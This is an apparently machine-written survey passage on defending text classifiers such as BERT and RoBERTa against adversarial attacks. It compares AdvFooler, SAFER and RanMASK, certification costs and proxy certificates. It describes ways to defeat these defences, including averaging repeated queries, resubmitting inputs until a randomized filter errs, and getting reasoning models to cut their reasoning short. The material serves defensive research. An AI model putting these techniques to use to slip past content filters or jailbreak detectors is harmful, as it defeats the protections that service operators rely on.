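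*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) uses noise to detect jailbreak prompts. Successful jailbreak prompts tend to be fragile, and suitable noise makes many of them fail, so that the model's own safeguards respond. Adding noise to the input embeddings worked better there than changing the prompt or adding noise to a middle layer, but it was among the weaker choices in AdvFooler's tests on IMDB. The goals differ, however, since a jailbreak detector needs noise that changes the model's response to an attack, while AdvFooler needs noise that changes the scores without changing the label.

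## Smoothing and inference-only noise in the same tests

Hoang and colleagues tested AdvFooler, SAFER and RanMASK under the same conditions. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on AG News and IMDB and measured clean accuracy on the full test sets. They then attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each dataset with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack.

The rules come from Li and colleagues' 2021 comparison of defences. The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% of those in a film review, and may try at most 50 replacements per word. The attacker may make at most 50 queries per word of the text, or 2,150 for a 43-word news item. Li and colleagues set this cap because almost no model stays accurate if the attacker can make a very large number of queries. The cap still allows a full search, because these attacks replace each word at most once.

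The table gives accuracy under TextFooler. The clean accuracies are those of BERT.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, BERT | AG News, RoBERTa | IMDB, clean | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 36.8% | 41.0% | 92.1% | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| SAFER | 94.4% | 46.7% | 50.3% | 92.1% | 50.5% | 63.6% |
| RanMASK | 90.1% | 54.6% | 54.2% | 92.6% | 35.8% | 54.1% |
| AdvFooler | 93.7% | 50.1% | 53.3% | 91.9% | 49.1% | 63.7% |

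RanMASK did best on AG News, but its clean accuracy with BERT was about 3.5 points below AdvFooler's. On IMDB, SAFER and AdvFooler were level and well ahead of RanMASK. With 1,000 texts, a gap of up to about four points between two defences could be due to chance, so the table shows no clear difference between SAFER and AdvFooler.

AdvFooler may have reduced clean accuracy on AG News by more than Hoang and colleagues report. They calculate a loss of 0.5 points from 94.2%, but they also list 95.1% for undefended BERT. The attack success rates imply that 94.2% was BERT's accuracy on the 1,000 attacked texts, whereas AdvFooler's 93.7% comes from the full test set. On the full test set, the loss would be about 1.5 points, above their one-point limit.

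All the defences did much worse against MAYA, an attack that replaces words and paraphrases whole phrases. On AG News, BERT's accuracy under MAYA was 4.8% without a defence, 17.0% with SAFER, 19.8% with RanMASK and 21.0% with AdvFooler.

### Tests by other groups

Hoang and colleagues designed AdvFooler, one of the defences they compared, so tests of it by other groups would be valuable, but a literature search found none.

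Li and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on RanMASK, found the same order for the two smoothing methods with BERT under TextFooler. RanMASK did better on AG News, with 37.9% to SAFER's 31.8%, and SAFER did better on IMDB, with 39.5% to 22.0%. However, accuracy under attack was lower overall. Undefended BERT kept only 19.1% on AG News, about half what Hoang and colleagues measured under the same stated limits.

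Two other results from 2021 affect how much we can trust the newer ranking. Li and colleagues gave SAFER a different synonym table from the attacker's. When SAFER used the attacker's table, its accuracy on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%, a far larger change than the gap between SAFER and AdvFooler. They also found that FreeLB++, which needs neither a vote nor random noise at test time, was more accurate than both smoothing methods under TextFooler, with 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB. Hoang and colleagues compared AdvFooler with the older, weaker FreeLB.

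Published figures can also differ because defenders combine predictions in different ways. *MaskPure* lists 78.4% for SAFER and 77.1% for RanMASK, which match the results Zeng and colleagues got by counting votes. Li and colleagues averaged scores, which gives attackers more information.

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, extended the comparison to six datasets and newer models, but the seven existing defences they tested included neither smoothing nor inference-only noise. They still used TextFooler and TextBugger because the standard software library offers little support for attacks developed after 2020. They also repeated a warning from earlier research about an "illusion of robustness", in which a model with extreme, badly calibrated scores can seem hard to attack only because its scores barely move when the attacker edits the text.

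### Comparing at similar clean accuracy

RanMASK led on AG News when its masking rate was 90%. Hoang and colleagues retrained it with a rate of 30% to bring its clean accuracy close to AdvFooler's. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextBugger | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 35.2% | 36.8% | 46.5% |
| RanMASK, 90% masking | 90.1% | 52.5% | 54.6% | 61.1% |
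| RanMASK, 30% masking | 93.5% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 42.9% |
| AdvFooler | 93.7% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 53.4% |

At 30% masking, RanMASK did worse than no defence under all three attacks, and the same happened with RoBERTa. This is surprising because Zeng and colleagues had found that RanMASK gave some protection even at 5% masking.

The 30% masking rate may also have been lower than necessary. Zeng and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 93.9% for RoBERTa at 75% masking, while Hoang and colleagues measured 93.3% at only 30%. If Zeng and colleagues' figure is right, a well-trained RanMASK could match AdvFooler's clean accuracy while masking far more words. Higher masking rates generally protect better when the defender averages scores.

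The case for AdvFooler over RanMASK is stronger on IMDB, where no adjustment is needed because RanMASK already had slightly higher clean accuracy. With BERT, RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler was 13 points lower than AdvFooler's. SAFER, however, had higher clean accuracy than AdvFooler on both datasets and about the same accuracy under attack.

### Attacks prepared on the original model

In the HotFlip test, the attacker prepares each text on the model with the randomness switched off. Hoang and colleagues ran this test on both RanMASK and AdvFooler. RanMASK kept 85.3% accuracy on AG News and 84.1% on IMDB, while AdvFooler kept 48.3% on AG News and 77.3% on IMDB.

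RanMASK hides most of the edits before classifying, whereas AdvFooler classifies the full text. Suppose HotFlip changes 12 words in a 40-word news item and each of RanMASK's masked copies shows four words. About 22% of the copies show none of the changed words, and the average copy shows about one. HotFlip selects edits for their combined effect on the full text, but few of them appear together in any one copy.

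The test still favours RanMASK, because HotFlip did not account for the masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how an attacker can do so with expectation over transformation. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker can average the gradients over many randomly masked copies of the text and search for edits that work on most of them. Such an attack would probably lower the 85.3%, but the certificate would still hold for small numbers of changed words.

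### Averaging repeated answers

An attacker who sees only scores can use the same idea by sending each text m times and averaging the answers. This is the repeated-query attack. If each score has noise of variance V, the average has variance

V / m

The defender relies on the same arithmetic when voting over n random copies, where the variance of the observed vote share is p(1 − p)/n.

In the earlier example of AdvFooler's noise, an attacker who queried once per word wrongly ranked "grades" above "football" about 17% of the time. If the attacker averages ten queries per word, the standard deviation of each score falls from 0.3 to 0.095, and the error rate falls to about 0.1%.

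Under the usual query cap, an attacker who sends each text ten times can try only 215 different texts for a 43-word news item. Ranking the words uses 43 of them, which leaves enough to try all 50 replacements for only three words.

Hoang and colleagues added repeated queries to TextBugger and TextFooler and tested the modified attacks on BERT defended by AdvFooler. They give the query budgets but not the number of repeats.

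| Attack | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFooler, single queries | 50.1% | 50.1% | 42.4% | 49.1% |
| AdvFooler, repeated queries, same budget | 72.2% | 70.2% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| AdvFooler, repeated queries, ten times the budget | 40.5% | 41.0% | 38.6% | 41.2% |
| No defence, single queries | 35.2% | 36.8% | 9.2% | 11.9% |

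With the same query budget, repetition made the attacks much weaker because they ran out of queries. With ten times the budget, repetition removed about two thirds of AdvFooler's gain on AG News, but 79% to 89% of the gain remained on IMDB.

The 49.1% in the last column comes from the main results. The paper's table of repeated-query results gives 40.7%, which is probably a copying error, because that is AdvFooler's figure for BERT-Attack. With 40.7%, the larger budget would seem not to have helped TextFooler at all.

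The gain on IMDB may have persisted for two reasons. Individual words matter less in a long review, so a small amount of leftover noise can hide the differences between their effects. Averaging also recovers the noisy model's mean output, which may differ from the original model's output. The HotFlip results on IMDB suggest that the noise moves this mean towards the correct label, and averaging over more repeats would not remove that shift.

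Hoang and colleagues conclude that repeated queries are of limited practical use against AdvFooler. That conclusion is reasonable for attackers on a fixed budget, but on AG News a patient attacker can undo most of the defence's effect. The test is also brief, and the paper's limitations section still lists this kind of attacker for future work.

#### Repeated queries in other text and image tests

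Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested their own defence against repeated queries. A detector flags suspicious texts, and the defender replaces 25% of their words with random synonyms before classifying them. The classifier has also trained on such texts. Averaging five answers lowered accuracy under attack by only 2 to 7 points. Under TextFooler, for example, it fell from 72.3% to 65.8% on SST-2 and from 89.2% to 87.3% on IMDB.

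Wang and colleagues offer three explanations for why averaging helps less with text than with images:

- The attacker can choose from only a finite number of meaningful sentences, and few of them may fool the model under most random substitutions.
- Text attacks usually try one replacement after another instead of following a gradient, so they gain less from a precise estimate of it.
- Averaging mainly filters out texts that fool the model only by luck.

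The third explanation is incomplete, because averaging also makes the importance scores more accurate. Five repeats is also a small number, and the detector may account for some of the remaining accuracy. But the first explanation is plausible, because an attacker who averages over random substitutions is in effect attacking a smoothed classifier, which should be harder to fool than the original model.

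Averaging repeated queries weakened the defence more in the image tests of *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, which comes from the same group as AdvFooler and also adds noise to hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack reduced an image network's accuracy to 54.5% with 1,000 single queries, 37.3% with 1,000 queries in groups of ten, and 21.1% with 10,000 queries in groups of ten. In the text experiment, repeating queries without increasing their total number had the opposite effect. One likely reason is that Square can start changing the image at once, while a text attack first uses a query on every word. Results differed even among image attacks. Against one that estimates gradients, repeating each query ten times within the same total raised accuracy slightly.

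*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why averaging answers to repeated queries may help an attacker only to a limited extent. It derives an upper bound on the error of an attacker who estimates gradients from noisy answers. More repeats lower the bound, but one term depends on the amount of noise and does not shrink. This is weak support for the defence, because an upper bound does not prove that the attacker's error will be large. The analysis also covers continuous changes to an image, so it does not apply directly to replacing words.

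### Attackers who try again

An attacker may not need to average anything. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider someone who resubmits the same input until the classifier makes a mistake. They call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

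1 − (1 − s)^m

With s at 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. A classifier without randomness always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating an attempt doesn't help.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues. They compared the usual version, which draws fresh noise for each answer, with one that fixes the random seed to reuse the same noise. Averaged over test images, the two are equally accurate on the first attempt. As the number of attempts grew, the accuracy of the usual version fell below that of the fixed version, even with 100 noisy copies per answer.

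The formula follows from probability, so it also applies to text, though it affects the two families of defences unequally. A smoothed classifier can make s very small by running more copies, unless the vote is close. AdvFooler answers from a single run, so s stays as large as the noise makes it.

Fixing AdvFooler's random seed would weaken the defence. If every query received the same noise, the scores for the full text and for the text without one word would have similar errors, which would largely cancel when the attacker subtracted one score from the other.

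#### Where the robustness comes from

Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness is not what makes these defences robust. They fixed the random seed in three image defences and attacked each with full knowledge of the model. For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once the defender used at least five copies. A defence that adjusts images with an energy-based model gave nearly identical results either way. For DiffPure, which removes noise with a diffusion model, accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when alternating between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Alternating between three patterns was enough to match fresh noise. The protection therefore came mostly from averaging or from removing noise.

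This finding supports smoothing but doesn't settle how useful AdvFooler is. Lucas and colleagues studied attackers who know the model, and they accept that randomness helps against query-based attacks, which AdvFooler is meant to stop.

Wang and colleagues' experiments come closer to separating the two effects for text. In one test, they ran a spelling checker on each text and then swapped in random synonyms, without retraining BERT or taking a vote. The table gives accuracy on SST-2.

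| When the defender randomizes the text | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 36.2% | 11.8% |
| Only after the attack has finished | 59.6% | 35.2% |
| At every query during the attack | 74.5% | 68.5% |

In the second row, the attacker searches without interference, so the gain comes from undoing harmful edits. Undoing edits accounts for about 60% of the total gain under TextFooler and 40% under BERT-Attack. The rest probably comes from misleading the search, and this part is the most vulnerable to an attack that repeats its queries.

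#### The defenders' reply

Defenders reply that repeated queries have drawbacks for attackers. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) argues that an averaging attacker must also consider efficiency, and *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense* adds that many similar queries may raise suspicion. Several detection systems check for this pattern.

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, exclude retries from their definition of a successful attack. The attacker may submit only one altered version of each original for scoring, because otherwise the same success could count many times. Attackers with full knowledge could defeat three randomized image defences, but more randomness forced them to make larger changes or search for longer. Sharad and colleagues conclude that randomness may be enough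 where a service can limit the size of the changes or the attacker's time.

The reply is convincing against averaging, which may take up to 21,500 nearly identical queries for one news item under the larger budget. It is much weaker against retries, because ten submissions of the same comment from different accounts may attract no attention, and the attacker only needs to see whether the comment appeared.

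### What a certificate adds

The accuracy figures in these tests depend on the attack program and its budget. A certificate, for which AdvFooler has no equivalent, covers every allowed edit, so it holds whatever attack program is used and however many queries it makes, even if the attacker averages the answers or has the model's weights.

The guarantee covers only certain edits, and the benchmark lets attackers go well beyond them. They may change 12 words in a 43-word news item and 21 in a 215-word review. At 90% masking, RanMASK can certify at most six changed words, so its certificate doesn't guarantee the 54.6% it measured on AG News. SAFER's certificate can cover all 12 changes, but only if every new word comes from its synonym table.

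At a 95% confidence level, up to 50 in 1,000 texts could wrongly receive a certificate. An attacker cannot raise this rate by sending more queries, because the defender computes each certificate from a separate set of random copies.

An attacker can still defeat a certified text by resubmitting it. The certificate guarantees that the right label keeps a majority over all possible copies, but a working system takes its vote from only a sample of them. If an attack lowers the vote share to 0.505, a vote among 100 copies returns the wrong label about 46% of the time, so a few retries will usually succeed. The defender can prevent this by requiring the vote share to stay above 0.60 after any allowed edit. A vote among 100 copies would then be wrong at most about 2% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 copies almost never. However, fewer texts would qualify. For RanMASK at 90% masking with β =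 1, certifying a 40-word text against one changed word would require an initial vote share of 0.70 instead of 0.60.

Fixing the seed would also stop retries, but Lucas and colleagues point out that the certificate no longer holds if the attacker knows the seed. The attacker could then look for an edit that fools those particular copies, even if it would not fool most others. In their image tests, knowing the noise gave attackers almost no advantage once the defender used five or more copies.

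## What the defences cost to run, and attempts to make them cheaper

Smoothing a classifier takes compute once for training on perturbed texts, again for a vote on every incoming text, and much more for each text that needs a certificate. AG News, for example, has 120,000 training texts, and Hoang and colleagues trained their classifiers for ten rounds, so the model processes 1.2 million texts. Each one takes about as much compute as three forward passes, because training also involves calculating how to adjust the weights, which brings the total to the equivalent of about 3.6 million passes. A vote among 100 copies of each text uses the same amount after 36,000 texts, and certification with the 6,000 copies per text that Zeng and colleagues used does so after 600.

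For a busy service, training is therefore the smallest of the three costs. The main obstacle to it is access to the weights.

### Waiting time and total computation

A graphics processor can run many copies of a text at once, as a batch. If the processor would otherwise be nearly idle, a batch of 50 short copies may take little longer than one. Once the processor is fully used, doubling the number of copies doubles the time. A defender can split 2,000 copies among ten processors to cut the user's wait to about a tenth, but the total computation stays the same, and none of the ten can handle other requests in the meantime.

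Small devices can only process small batches. Lin and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of one image through SqueezeNet, a small network. This took 33 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a compact board with a graphics processor, and 691 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4.

A forward pass also takes more compute on longer text. At a deletion rate of 90%, CERT-ED's copies are about a tenth as long as RanMASK's, so the classifier processes them much faster.

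### How many copies a certificate needs

The smallest useful sample is easy to calculate when all n copies get the same label. If the true vote share is p, the chance of a unanimous vote is pⁿ. The confidence lower bound is the value of p at which this chance equals α, the permitted error rate:

lower bound = α^(1/n)

The defender therefore needs at least ln α / ln t copies to show that p is above a threshold t. The table gives this minimum for RanMASK with a 40-word text, 90% masking and β = 1.

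| Changed words covered | Vote share needed | Copies at 95% confidence | Copies at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 9 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.777 | 12 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.855 | 20 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 40 | 92 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 401 | 924 |

Extending the guarantee to a sixth word takes ten times as many copies of the text as extending it to a fifth, because the defender must show that fewer than 1% of all possible copies would get a different label. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% only multiplies the number of copies by about 2.3.

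Most votes are not unanimous, and each dissenting copy raises the number of copies needed. If the true vote share is 0.95, a certificate for five words takes nearly 400 copies instead of 40. Even then, the sample will fail to certify five words about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to be below 0.95 as above it.

For images, extra copies keep increasing the certified radius, but slowly. With 99.9% confidence and unanimous votes, the formula of Cohen and colleagues certifies a radius of about 2.5σ from 1,000 copies and about 3.8σ from 100,000. For RanMASK at 90% masking, the limit is six words however many copies are used, so extra copies only help texts whose vote share is close to one of the thresholds.

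### Measured running times

Hoang and colleagues timed BERT on the 25,000 test reviews in IMDB, cutting each review to at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table lists these times alongside accuracy under the TextFooler attack. TMD, which Dang Nguyen Minh and Anh Tuan Luu published in 2022, moves a text's internal vector towards the region where the vectors of ordinary texts lie.

| Defence | Time for 25,000 reviews | Compared with no defence | Accuracy under TextFooler |
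|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 s | 1.0 | 11.9% |
| FreeLB | 75 s | 1.0 | 28.9% |
| AdvFooler | 77 s | 1.03 | 49.1% |
| TMD | 100 s | 1.3 | 45.1% |
| RanMASK | 1,752 s | 23.4 | 35.8% |
| SAFER | 1,772 s | 23.6 | 50.5% |

Hoang and colleagues do not state how many copies RanMASK and SAFER used. If the time grew in proportion to the number of copies, each used about 23. The usual 100 copies would explain the 23-fold slowdown only if running the model took 17 of the 75 seconds in the undefended test and the rest went to work done once per review, such as loading the text. Other defenders can choose to use fewer copies, and with ten, both methods would take less than half as long.

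In a separate run, RSMI took 1,015 seconds, nearly 12 times as long as AdvFooler, which took 87. Moon and colleagues had measured RSMI at only 3.5 times the undefended time, but on shorter texts. AdvFooler's time differed by ten seconds between the two runs, so its measured overhead of two seconds is too small to distinguish from zero.

Despite that extra time, RSMI's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB was 51.4%, only 2.3 points above AdvFooler's. The difference was larger under BERT-Attack on AG News, where RSMI had 63.3% accuracy and AdvFooler had 53.4%.

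The defender also has to run the model on the attacker's queries. TextFooler made an average of 2,392 queries per review against RanMASK. At 23 copies per answer, an attack on one review requires about 55,000 forward passes. An attacker could overload the service this way, so a defender who uses voting has an extra reason to limit the number of queries per user.

### Stopping once the vote is clear

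Much of the sampling is unnecessary, because a few copies are often enough to show that a text will easily pass or fail. Horváth and colleagues use this in a method called adaptive sampling. The defender first fixes the radius to certify, then works through stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh copies. After each stage, the defender computes a lower and an upper confidence bound on the vote share:

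- If the lower bound is high enough for the chosen radius, the defender issues the certificate and stops.
- If the upper bound is too low, a certificate is very unlikely and the defender gives up.
- Otherwise the defender moves on to the next stage.

Testing four times gives four chances of a false certificate, so each test may use only a quarter of the permitted error rate. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of the usual 100,000 to make up for this stricter limit.

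In one test on CIFAR-10, 75.4% of images needed only the first stage. The 3.0% that reached the last stage accounted for about 80% of the copies. The average was about 4,900 copies per image, a 20-fold reduction from a fixed 100,000. With a larger target radius, the reduction was only about sixfold, because a hundred copies are too few to establish the higher vote share required.

The largest saving, 55-fold, came from an ensemble of ten networks with a small target radius. Horváth and colleagues also skipped the other five networks whenever the first five agreed on a noisy copy, a shortcut that keeps the certificate valid. Running time dropped 67-fold, and certified accuracy did not fall.

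Adaptive sampling does not require the input to be an image. A defender who wanted to certify RanMASK against five changed words could sample in three stages, each with a third of the 5% error rate. If all the masked copies of a text received the same label, the defender would need 55 copies, compared with the 5,000 that Zeng and colleagues used for every text. The certificate would cover only five changed words, even if the text could have been certified against six.

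Adaptive sampling saves less when the defender wants the largest radius that each input allows. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested two adaptive methods with this goal on CIFAR-10. The methods used an average of 5,883 and 7,281 copies per image, compared with 10,000 for fixed sampling.

### Predicting the vote share without sampling

Two methods from 2026 try to avoid noisy copies altogether when certifying an input. Both were developed for images.

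#### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues run the network once on the unaltered image and use gradients to estimate how small changes to the pixels would alter the network's internal features. If the features respond in proportion to the noise, the defender can calculate how the noise would spread the scores. The method converts this spread into a distribution over the labels' probabilities and draws 100,000 samples from it. These samples take little compute because drawing them does not require running the network.

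The time to certify an image fell from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 on ImageNet and from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 on CIFAR-10. The speedup was greatest on the Raspberry Pi, where the time fell from 691 seconds to 1.4, a factor of 494.

However, the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not any difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. A theorem in the paper bounds the error of the final conversion, but not the error from assuming a proportional response. The radius is therefore an estimate, without the guarantee that ordinary smoothing provides.

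The method would be hard to apply to RanMASK or CERT-ED, because they hide or delete most of a text and gradients can only approximate the effect of small changes.

#### RRISE

Park and colleagues run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record each label's share of the votes. They then adapt a copy of the classifier to predict these shares from the clean image in one forward pass.

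The predictions may be too high, so Park and colleagues compare them with sampled lower bounds on a separate set of images. This gives a safety margin δ. If the network predicts a vote share of q for the leading label, the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(q − δ)

On four image datasets, certified accuracy with RRISE was within 0.84 percentage points of the result from sampling 10,000 copies. On CIFAR-10, it was 70.3% with RRISE and 70.9% with sampling. These figures use a confidence level of 75%, so as many as one in four of the lower bounds could be too high. Certificates from ordinary smoothing usually have a confidence level of 95% to 99.9%.

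RRISE uses compute to prepare its training images before it saves any on certification. Its total compute fell below that of fixed sampling after certifying 50,000 to 100,000 images, and below that of the two adaptive methods after about 180,000 to 210,000 on CIFAR-10. The first range is close to the size of the training sets because preparing each training image takes about as much compute as certifying one new image. On that basis, a version for AG News would use less compute than fixed sampling after roughly 120,000 texts.

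A more serious problem is that the safety margin assumes new images resemble the ones used to set it. An attacked image may not, because the attacker can choose it to make the second network overconfident. Even if the smoothed classifier keeps the right label after an attack, the service returns the answer of the second network, an ordinary network that takes no vote, so an attacker may be able to fool it directly. RRISE can estimate how robust a smoothed classifier is on ordinary inputs, but its guarantee does not cover the answers it gives under attack.

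### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, from November 2026, accounts for attacked inputs and includes a test on text. It replaces the certification sample with a proxy, a check that takes a single forward pass. In return, the defender accepts a limited rate of wrong approvals, averaged over many inputs.

#### Setting the threshold

The proxy makes one randomly altered copy of the text and looks at the score that the base classifier gives the predicted label. If the score is above a threshold λ, the proxy approves the prediction as robust. The defender sets λ in advance:

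1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled texts that are typical of ordinary traffic.
2. Run the full certificate on each one, for a chosen number of edits.
3. Make one altered copy of each text and record the base classifier's score.
4. Choose the lowest λ at which the proxy rarely approves a text that failed the full certificate.

Texts that pass the full certificate cannot cause a false approval, because no allowed edit can change their label. Suppose that the defender uses n texts and the proxy approves m of those that failed. The defender then requires

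(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α′

The added 1 allows for the next text also being a failure. The limit α′ is lower than the defender's target error rate, α, because an attack can make approval more likely. For the AG News test, the paper sets α′ = α × p_del^r, where r is the number of edits and p_del is CERT-ED's deletion rate. With α at 5%, a deletion rate of 90% and three edits, α′ is about 3.6%.

The preparation takes a million passes, 2,000 for each of 500 texts. The defender will have saved that many passes after certifying about 500 texts, far sooner than with RRISE.

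#### What an average guarantee allows

The proxy's guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of all inputs both have their label changed by an attack and are approved by the proxy, even if the attacker changes every input in the worst allowed way. An ordinary certificate applies to one particular text, whereas the proxy's guarantee may hold overall but fail for certain kinds of text.

On CIFAR-10, for example, the full certificate did not support about 6% of the proxy's approvals at a radius of 0.12. The figure was 12% for cats and deer, but about 4% for ships. A content filter could likewise make most of its errors on one topic or dialect. The defender could set a separate threshold for each class, but this would need more calibration data.

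The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Because the proxy uses fresh randomness each time, an attacker can resubmit a text until it gets through.

#### Results on AG News

The test on AG News used RoBERTa with CERT-ED's random deletions. The full certificate covers any mixture of edits, while the paper presents the proxy as covering only inserted tokens. The table shows the share of texts that each approved. False approvals are texts that the proxy approved but the full certificate did not.

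| Edits covered | Full certificate | Proxy | False approvals, share of all texts | False approvals, share of the proxy's approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% | 15% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 36% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 73% |

For one edit, the proxy keeps most of the certificates. For three, it keeps well under half, and the full certificate does not support about one in seven of its approvals. For five, the guarantee is almost meaningless. A proxy that approved 4.5% of texts at random would also satisfy the 5% limit, because its errors cannot outnumber its approvals.

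#### Inserted and deleted words

The formula for α′ appears to have insertions and deletions the wrong way round. Suppose the base classifier gives a high score to every copy containing the word "final" and a low score to all others. The proxy never approves a text without that word. If an attacker inserts it and the deletion rate is 90%, the word remains in one copy in ten, so the proxy approves the text 10% of the time. Under the paper's formula, the chance of approval can grow only by a factor of 1/0.9, so it would stay at zero.

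That limit does hold when an attacker deletes a word. The guarantee on AG News therefore covers deletions instead of insertions.

An upper limit on the error rate under insertions can be calculated from the published results, assuming a deletion rate of 90%, which fits the false-approval rates in the first three rows. With three inserted tokens, 27.1% of the copies contain at least one of them. In the worst case, the proxy approves all such copies of the 38.2% of texts that lack a full certificate, which adds 10.4 percentage points to the error rate. The remaining copies contribute at most 2.7 points, for a total of about 13%. For one inserted token, the same calculation gives 5.1%, close to the promised 5%.

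#### The remaining cost

The proxy replaces only the certification sample. In the ImageNet test, ordinary smoothing used 50 passes to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. With the proxy, the total fell to 51 passes, almost all of them used to choose the label. At a radius of 0.14, the certified share fell from 70.1% to 56.1%.

A defender who wants to keep more certificates can run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. This certified 72.4% of the ImageNet images with an average of 829 passes. The share is slightly higher than with the full certificate alone because it includes the proxy's false approvals. This method saves fewer passes when the proxy rejects more inputs. With the same sample sizes on AG News, the average would be about 620 passes for one edit and 1,530 for three.

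The version that needs the least compute makes a single pass, using one altered copy for both the label and the approval. Its label can therefore change from one run to the next, as with AdvFooler, and the guarantee covers the random label and the approval together. Setting the threshold does not require a full certificate.

### A budget for a million texts a day

BERT took 75 seconds to process 25,000 IMDB reviews, or 333 forward passes per second. Lin and colleagues' ImageNet figure works out to about 810 per second on an A100, a data-centre processor, for an image model similar in size to BERT. The table uses these rates to estimate roughly how many processors a service would need if they ran continuously.

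| Passes per text | Passes per day | Processors at 333 passes per second | Processors at 810 passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 50 million | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 2 billion | 70 | 29 |

Assuming a processor rents for $2 an hour, running the classifier at the faster rate costs about $0.70 a day with one pass per text, $34 with a vote among 50 copies and $1,370 with 2,000 passes to certify each text. Many services that use a model of this size could afford a vote on every text. Certifying every text costs 40 times as much and may be hard to justify for ordinary comments or reviews.

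The service could instead take a vote on every text and certify only those that matter most, such as posts that a user has appealed. If these made up 1% of the total, certifying them with 2,000 passes each would add 20 million passes a day, fewer than the voting requires.

Short texts would need less computation than these figures suggest, especially with CERT-ED, while larger models would need far more. A language model with seven billion parameters does roughly 60 times as much arithmetic per token as BERT. At the same hardware efficiency, certifying every text with such a model would take well over a thousand processors. CluCERT uses less computation than SelfDenoise, which matters most for models this large, but CluCERT's certificate is not valid as it stands.

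### Spending the computation on longer reasoning

A defender with a large language model could use the extra computation to let the model reason for longer about one copy of the text. Each token of reasoning requires a forward pass, but that pass takes less computation than reading the whole text again. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach on two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). As the models reasoned for longer, many attacks succeeded less often, although the researchers had not trained the models on those attacks. In several tasks the success rate approached zero. There were exceptions, and attackers could sometimes get a model to cut its reasoning short.

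Longer reasoning needs no synonym table or masking rate, and it may help with edits that no certificate covers. But it doesn't limit how far an edit can change the answer, so the evidence applies only to the attacks that the researchers tried. Running the model several times on the same text doesn't set a limit either, because the attacker's words are in the input every time. A certificate would still require a vote over randomly altered copies, with the longer reasoning repeated for each copy.
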